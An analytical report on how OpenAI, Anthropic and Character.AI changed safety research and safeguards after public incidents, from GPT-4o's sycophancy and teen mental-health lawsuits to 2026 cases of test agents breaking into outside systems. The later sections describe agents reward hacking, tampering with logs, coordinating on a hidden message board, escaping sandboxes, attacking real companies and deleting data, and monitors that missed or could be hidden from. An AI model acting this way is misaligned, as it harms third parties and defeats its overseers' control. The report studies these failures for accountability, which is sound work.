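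The two organisations also ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. The voices at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot most tended to report more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with other people.

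That last result does not show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

OpenAI released these studies a month before its trouble with GPT-4o and five months before the Raine family sued, so neither event could have prompted them, though earlier publicity might have. In 2024, a Florida mother sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, over her son's suicide.

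### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-4o update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear to the company by Sunday, 27 April. Staff made two fixes. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

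OpenAI then explained what it thought had gone wrong. In one stage of training, it scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, much as Sharma and colleagues had reported in 2023.

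The relevant research was already public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy.

OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. Its automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also disclosed that it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of its release process.

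OpenAI promised to change how it evaluates models before launch by adding sycophancy tests and treating personality faults as a reason to block a release. It also said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become a larger part of its safety work, but it did not name a study or a research question.

The company described the harm as a risk to mental health and a source of over-reliance, but did not identify an injured user. One was identified in a lawsuit four months later.

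### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months and offered to help write a note, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* (2025). OpenAI later argued in court that it was not to blame.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) appeared on 26 August, the day the parents filed the suit. It does not name the family. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but was doing so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases".

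OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to steer people towards help. It now acknowledged that this training could become less effective in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke the company's rules. The software that blocks dangerous content also sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were.

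Most of the planned responses were safeguards, including parental controls and one-click access to emergency services, and another was a fix to the blocking software. OpenAI also said it was looking for ways to make a model behave reliably across separate conversations, which was closer to research. The aim was that someone who mentions suicide in one chat would still get an appropriate response in the next.

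Some of this work had clearly begun before the suit. OpenAI referred to a post from a few weeks earlier, apparently *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) of 4 August. More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries were already advising the company. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5, launched earlier in August, gave poor responses in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. To calculate that figure, it must already have had some way of measuring the problem.

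The following week, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan for the next 120 days. The company would route sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, and introduce the parental controls within a month. OpenAI again stressed that the work was already under way. It had an obvious reason to say this, having just been sued, but the GPT-5 figure supports the claim.

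### The October tests

By 27 October, OpenAI had retrained GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the method. Staff wrote "taxonomies", detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and which responses are acceptable. They had outside clinicians review the definitions, used the guides to train the model, and measured the result. More than 170 clinicians took part, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's.

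To measure the change, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. It also used an automated grader to score the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and estimated how often the model responded badly in real use.

| Area | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: acceptable responses, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | Real use: estimated fall in unacceptable responses |
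|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% and 97% | About 80% |

The automated scores are probably the weakest evidence about ordinary use, although they look the most impressive. OpenAI picked conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the previous model's score of 27% does not mean that it mishandled most real conversations about psychosis. OpenAI also used its taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it, so a high score mainly shows that the model had learned the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

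The clinicians' ratings are a better check on whether that behaviour was right, and they show smaller gains. However, the raters belonged to OpenAI's own network and agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. All three measures concern what the model wrote. Finding out whether users were safer would require following them over time, as the March trial did.

The retraining was a fix, though much broader than withdrawing an update. The hotlines, rerouting and break reminders were safeguards, and the new tests were evaluations. OpenAI also did some deployment-stage research (research on how a system affects people in real use) when it estimated how many users show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or unusual attachment to ChatGPT.

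The most lasting change was probably to the release process. OpenAI already tested new models for responses about suicide and self-harm. In October, it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future releases. Emotional reliance had been the subject of a published study in March and a research topic outside the release process in May.

### Tests and grants in 2026

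In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it had developed evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health, a step that follows directly from its earlier admission. Its October results had already included a set of difficult long conversations, on which it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable. OpenAI also reported in the update that a court had combined several of the mental health lawsuits into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

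In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a safeguard that the company had suggested in its August post. Adults can nominate a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

The clearest research spending went to people outside OpenAI. In December, the company's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent projects. Suggested subjects included how symptoms appear in a particular culture and slang that automated filters may miss. OpenAI asked for general insights and for practical products such as datasets and tests. By late January, it had received more than 1,000 applications and notified the successful applicants. Its announcement does not name the recipients or their topics.

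Critics called the programme "grantwashing". In an article that UC Riverside (2025) excerpted, scientists who study child development and AI pointed out that OpenAI had announced the money a week after its lawyers denied responsibility for a teenager's death. Grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. At that price, the entire programme would pay for about three projects. The critics' more serious complaint was that OpenAI holds the records of how people use ChatGPT, which outside researchers need to study the chatbot's effects properly.

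A second programme, in September 2026, partly addressed the complaint about size. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for studies of people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. The published call does not offer applicants access to OpenAI's usage records.

OpenAI told grant reviewers to consider scientific rigour, feasibility and other familiar criteria, as well as whether a project examined "a topic relevant to current public discourse on AI". It said it might also favour work that could soon inform policy and regulatory decisions. This is rare written evidence that public attention influences which topics a developer funds. However, the public discourse criterion applies to grants, and OpenAI has published no similar rule for its own researchers.

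In the same call, OpenAI asks how well a proposal complements its internal research agenda, which suggests that it has one on the subject. Grant recipients must send OpenAI a final report but need not publish it. OpenAI expected their first interim updates in early 2027, so as of December 2026 it is too soon to judge the results. In November, OpenAI pledged another $2 million to an international research network on AI and children, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*.

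Developers also helped to pay for independent testing. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May (Duffy, 2026, *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*). The institute started with an annual budget of $20 million from backers including Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense said funders would have no say in the research.

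OpenAI's money does not seem to have made Common Sense more lenient towards it. In October, Common Sense rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". It found that the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for stricter chatbot laws, so it has a reason to publicise the finding. Still, directing people in crisis to help was one of the oldest safeguards OpenAI described in August 2025.

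A larger test in November found that such faults were common across the industry. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using 983 variants of 106 starting scenarios. The researchers ran them with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager. Without the instruction, most chatbots became less safe when the simulated teenager pushed back. For more than 80% of them, the rate of failure to keep within safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

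This looks a lot like the weakness Sharma and colleagues measured in 2023, when assistants gave up correct answers under mild pressure. But the new researchers connected to the models directly, so their test may have bypassed protections in the companies' own apps, such as age checks.

### Character.AI

OpenAI kept its product open to teenagers and tried to make it safer. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters and imitations of celebrities, went further. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce age checks. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the decision came amid lawsuits, press investigations and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, into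 seven chatbot companies.

In a statement carried by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI said it was acting because of news reports and questions from regulators, including about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company dealt with this difficult research question by removing its teenage users, who made up roughly a tenth of its 20 million users.

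This safeguard reduced teenagers' exposure but didn't show what had harmed them. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, told Nolan that the design features that encourage emotional dependence remained in place for adults. She also warned that nobody had addressed how suddenly losing the characters might affect young people attached to them.

Character.AI also said it would launch and fund the AI Safety Lab, an independent non-profit that would research safety for AI entertainment, K-12 Dive reported. The company planned to invite academics, policymakers and other technology firms to join, but did not disclose how much it would spend, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

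No study from the lab appears to be public as of early December 2026. Its sponsor, Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The company had agreed earlier that year to settle several of the families' lawsuits. It will close the platform if no suitable buyer comes forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). The lab is unlikely to outlast the company without another funder.

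### Persona vectors

Public failures can also influence research at a company that did not cause them. In July 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and their collaborators published *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a chatbot's character shifts and how to control it. They cited as motivation three well-known cases involving other companies' chatbots: Microsoft's Bing threatening users in 2023, xAI's Grok praising Hitler, and OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming sycophantic.

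The method uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The team told a model to be sycophantic, then told it to avoid sycophancy, and asked it the same questions each time. They subtracted the average activations in one condition from those in the other to get a "persona vector" for sycophancy, and did the same for malice and for inventing facts.

Once they had a vector, they could measure how strongly the trait was present while the model was answering, and adjust the activations to strengthen or weaken it. They could also predict which training data would push a model towards the trait. Adding the vector during training, which the team compared to a vaccine, made the model less likely to pick up the trait, because it could fit the training data without shifting in that direction itself.

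The experiments used two fairly small open models, so they do not show that the method would have stopped the GPT-4o update. But they do address how training can unintentionally change a model's character, the question that OpenAI's rollback left open.

The dates make it unlikely that all three cases shaped the project. Grok's outburst came about three weeks before the paper, too late to have prompted the work. GPT-4o's failure came three months before, so it could have prompted the work, but only if the team moved quickly. The team also drew on a laboratory finding from early 2025 that training a model on a narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general. The researchers may have chosen the subject for scientific reasons and used the public failures to show readers why it mattered. A rival's failure is a convenient example because discussing it creates little legal risk for the company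 doing the study.

### Other possible causes

Of the subjects in OpenAI's October tests, psychosis and mania are the most likely to have been included because of reported cases. In August, OpenAI wrote that its first protections prioritized acute self-harm. It gave the example of someone who believes he can drive around the clock after two nights without sleep, and admitted that ChatGPT might treat this as play and subtly encourage it. Two months later, it had developed a taxonomy and a test for such conversations and retrained its model to handle them. But the company had measured responses in mental health emergencies before the Raine suit, so the suit alone cannot explain the work.

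Growth in ChatGPT use could explain much of the sequence without any particular incident. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than 900 million by February 2026. If the share of users in distress stayed the same, their number would have risen by about 80%. More people would have come to harm, and OpenAI would have had more reason to study them, even if no newspaper had reported a case. OpenAI also said in May 2025 that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

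The FTC's inquiry was under way before OpenAI published its October results, and US senators were pressing for new chatbot rules in the same months. The effect of this pressure on research is also hard to separate from the effect of the incidents. The Los Angeles Times credits the lawsuits against Character.AI with prompting new chatbot bills in California, so an incident may affect research indirectly, through the law.

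Some of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o might have happened even without the Raine family's lawsuit. OpenAI had planned the launch before the family sued, and it trained GPT-5 with a general safety method that teaches a model to be as helpful as it can within safe limits.

Public posts cannot show how much each cause contributed, because OpenAI decides what to publish and when. Dated internal records, such as research plans and staffing requests from before and after April 2025, would be better evidence. The lawsuits in California could make some of these records public unless the parties settle first, as they did in several cases against Character.AI.

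## What did developers change after their agents broke into outside systems?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, nine days apart, that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Both companies paused some training and testing, isolated their systems more thoroughly and extended their monitoring. They also did some new research, but it was a small part of their response and was mostly about kinds of failure they had already described.

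### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software to decide what protections they need. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a secret answer called a flag. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the sandboxes to keep agents off the internet and away from each other.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents found that they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, and could reach the internet through it. In early July, their activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and testing resumed. By 8 July, agents running an unreleased research model had created a new message board.

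Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. There were 198 such tasks among the 898 in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Some agents began looking for answers on outside services, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked the alert to the breach the next day, and the company admitted its involvement on 21 July.

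OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent a total of six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the report.

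Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. They had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

Many agents went on attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer, because they had read online that the scorer checks how an agent obtained the flag as well as whether the flag is right. OpenAI's internal version had no such check, so the extra work gained them nothing.

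OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident. The main one was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by completing a task in a way its developer did not intend. The agents also persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

OpenAI also failed to share warnings internally. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such warnings. More research on reward hacking would not have helped much with that problem, because the company already had the information and needed to get it to the right people.

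### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, and reported three incidents a week later. All three happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions for Anthropic's model, Claude, said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

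In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it concluded the accounts were real.

A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light in August, when Anthropic was assembling records for METR. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other case as severe. Members of Congress complained in their letter that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. This is the critics' inference, but Anthropic acknowledges that it started looking for incidents because of a rival's announcement.

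Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. If that were the whole explanation, closing the internet connection would have been enough. But in its later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

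Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

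Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two problems in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. An incident that first looked like a configuration error led to research on how models reason only because Anthropic kept investigating after it had an adequate practical explanation.

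### OpenAI's pauses and monitoring

OpenAI's first pause affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. In August, the company said it had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the decision to the intrusion and to early evidence about Astra's cyber capability. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after it published its report on the intrusion.

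A second pause followed in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

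During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its training systems. The company had already reduced the systems' outside connections after July but had kept some for services such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of those services. OpenAI patched the flaws and decided to train its most capable models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

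METR and Redwood found more weaknesses in a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The largest lasting change was probably to monitoring. Before July, OpenAI ran software that checked models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, in many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the intrusion. In August, it required monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert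 is false.

By late October, OpenAI's monitoring system used probes to check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then reviewed the first model's reasoning and actions, and investigative agents read the whole transcript to decide whether a person should step in.

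OpenAI replayed the July records through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used what it learned from that incident to improve its monitoring, so the September escape is a better test of the system. The system flagged that escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

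Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI said in August that it was investing "significantly more" in it, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* described the added cost as substantial. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment (work on making models act as their developers intend). Its account of the intrusion gives no number, so it is hard to tell how many were doing research rather than securing servers.

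OpenAI retrained its models too. It expanded its use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It was also building training tasks to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their original permissions during long jobs.

OpenAI began measuring how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the company used ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. Much of the danger may therefore have come from testing a very capable model without the protections that customers' versions have. But testers often remove those protections on purpose to learn what the model can do.

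In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader change, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called its proposal an aspiration and was still writing the framework. Almost two years earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that AI developers use safety cases.

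### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. For several weeks, it also stopped its higher-risk RL environments, which are training tasks with rules for rewarding the model. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most RL had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some environments remained paused until they could get manual review or better monitoring.

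The company built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. It also asked outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules, such as checking before each evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access.

Two of the rules came fairly directly from what went wrong. Testers should confirm that a task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no access. Anthropic thought its false claim that Claude had no internet access may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

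The most widely reported staffing change, Anthropic's move of 150 product engineers to security, began before the July disclosures. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as part of the company's reaction, but Anthropic's own post dates the effort to early April, when the company judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer.

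Anthropic had also started cleaning up its training environments before the incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. The company's own observations prompted this work, rather than any public incident.

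Anthropic suspected that remaining flaws of this kind had contributed to the July incidents and ran an experiment to test this. Researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. They then tested it in simulations that drew on OpenAI's intrusion and on another incident, reported by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

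The specially trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on building biological weapons if this would satisfy a grader. The same model before the extra training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that training on tasks that reward cheating can cause much wider misbehaviour, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that the spring clean-up is a major reason its released models behave better. A direct test would require training a comparable production model without the clean-up. Anthropic also said that cheating in training was not the only cause of its own incidents or those at other companies.

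This experiment is the clearest piece of new safety research in either company's response. It used a model organism, which is a model deliberately made to be misaligned. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to avoid this kind of research because the results could alarm the public. After the summer's disclosures, the public was already alarmed, and Anthropic could use the experiment to argue that its precautions were working.

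### Sorting the changes

The table groups the main changes by type. It leaves out the pauses because they gave staff time to make changes but didn't fix or test anything.

| Type | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Rebuilding the package service, patching flaws, retraining models to stop at broken tasks and distrust unauthorised instructions | Correcting misconfigured sandboxes, repairing or removing flawed training environments |
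| Safeguard | Frontier training without internet access, wider monitoring, the 30-minute rule, planned safety documentation | Blocking escape attempts, stronger sandboxes, rules for outside testers |
| Evaluation | Measuring attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym, using AI agents to test the sandboxes | Hacking tasks with no permitted solution, simulations of recent incidents, a test of biased reasoning |
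| Research | Tracing how cheating and unauthorised communication developed during training | The reward-hacking experiment, studies of why the models continued their attacks |

Some of these changes could go in a different row. OpenAI's retraining is a fix because it targets behaviour seen in July, but its methods could become more general. The company said it wanted techniques that would work against forms of misalignment nobody has foreseen. Its analysis of the training records is partly an investigation of one event, but it becomes useful to other developers if the explanation is right, for example that unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together.

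Anthropic's evaluations are closer to research than most, because it used them to compare models and look for causes. In a simulated hacking task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what their rate implied for real systems.

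Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of biased reasoning and found no single cause. More alignment training did reduce the behaviour on a test that the company had kept separate from training. Researchers can follow this up, but it is a modest result compared with the amount of security work both companies did.

Developers probably had to add protections first, because they cannot safely run more experiments on a model that keeps escaping. The balance between protections and research in these first few months is therefore a poor guide to how much research the incidents will eventually produce.

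### Which failures were already known

Researchers had known about reward hacking for years. OpenAI's account of the intrusion includes a well-known example from about a decade earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Anthropic had been building tools to catch reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, which turned out to be prone to it late in training.

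Anthropic had also described milder versions of its two problems in system cards. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had justified taking part in price-fixing after calling the practice unethical. Mythos Preview had been needlessly reckless in searching for users' credentials. Anthropic concluded that the 2026 incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before but did "not represent categorically new failure modes".

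METR had documented dozens of recent incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR urged developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate what caused the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers.

By April 2026, OpenAI had also published research on monitoring its internal coding agents' chains of thought for misalignment. The company had applied this method widely before the intrusion, but not to the tests where it turned out to be needed.

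Another OpenAI project is further evidence that the public incident did not prompt all the later work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions. The post appeared on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the pressure that followed the disclosure could not have prompted this work.

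The incidents, then, mainly gave companies a reason to spend more on reward hacking and monitoring, topics they had already chosen. Coordination between agents is more likely to have gained importance because of the intrusion, since it had been one of the rarest topics in Delaney and colleagues' count of papers.

The message board gave researchers a detailed real case. Agents divided up the work and offered each other help. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board, called the activity unethical and left. Researchers can now ask why some agents refused and others complied, which is hard to study with one agent at a time. In response, OpenAI announced training to make models more suspicious of instructions like the "GO" post. That training might work without explaining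 why the agents behaved differently.

Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's chain of thought after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. This problem deserves research and is a concern for any company that relies heavily on reading chains of thought. Anthropic's live blocking system caught the behaviour reliably, and OpenAI's internal probes may help because they do not depend only on what a model writes.

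### Research topics since October

OpenAI's published work from the autumn shows only limited signs of a change in topics. Its *Safety* news page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November. Two have titles clearly related to controlling or detecting misbehaving models: "How we detect frontier model misalignment" and an announcement of Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Both describe ways of protecting systems, which a company can publish about much sooner than it can finish a new research project. Other posts concern protections for teenagers, misuse of AI and new models.

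None of the nine titles announces a research grant. OpenAI had promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds independent alignment research, but it had already listed that pledge by April, so counting the money as a response to the intrusion would be a mistake.

The strongest sign of new outside work came in November, with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company agreed to let four organisations work with some of its internal models, data and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

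- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

Most of this work is evaluation, though Goodfire's could produce more general knowledge about how unwanted behaviour develops. The intrusion was only one reason for the programme. OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. California sued OpenAI the same week the programme was announced, citing 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach.

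Some researchers thought the access was too limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Access to staff matters because the warning in May was missed when teams failed to communicate, and outsiders might not discover that failure from model transcripts.

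OpenAI also appeared to be giving safety less independence. In July 2026, it merged its safety organisation into its research organisation. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which works on the severe risks covered by its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI denied this.

The merger is probably not a response to the intrusion, which OpenAI linked to its own agents only on 20 July. The merger could help safety researchers by bringing them closer to the people who train models, since some of the behaviour behind the intrusion developed during training. It could also make it harder for them to object to a training run that matters to their own managers. The dispute over the Preparedness team does not show which of these happened. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many people worked on each safety topic before and after July, and who had the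 authority to stop a run.

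## How closely does company research follow recorded harm?

Published counts suggest that AI research and recorded harm often concern different problems. Most of these counts compare the two over a single period, so they can't show whether an incident changed what anyone studied. That would require tracking research on the same topic before and after the incident.

### How to measure responsiveness

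Responsiveness is how far the share of research on a topic changes after the recorded harm on that topic changes. A researcher could measure it in four steps:

1. Sort incidents and papers into the same list of topics.
2. Calculate one topic's share of all incidents before and after a chosen date, such as the day a lawsuit became public.
3. Calculate the topic's share of papers for two matching periods, but start the second one later to allow for publication delay.
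4. Divide the change in the research share by the change in the harm share.

A result of 1 would mean the two shares changed by the same amount, and 0 would mean the research share did not change.

The method uses shares because the total numbers of incidents and safety papers are both growing. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Over the same years, safety papers at ten large conferences rose from 160 to 1,282, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026). Most topics would probably have gained both incidents and papers even if incident reports had no effect on what researchers studied.

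In this example with invented numbers, a developer faces a widely reported lawsuit over a user's emotional dependence on its chatbot. The table compares the year before the lawsuit with a year after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded incidents | 200 | 300 |
| Incidents involving emotional dependence | 10 (5%) | 60 (20%) |
| All safety papers by the developer | 40 | 60 |
| Papers on emotional dependence | 2 (5%) | 6 (10%) |

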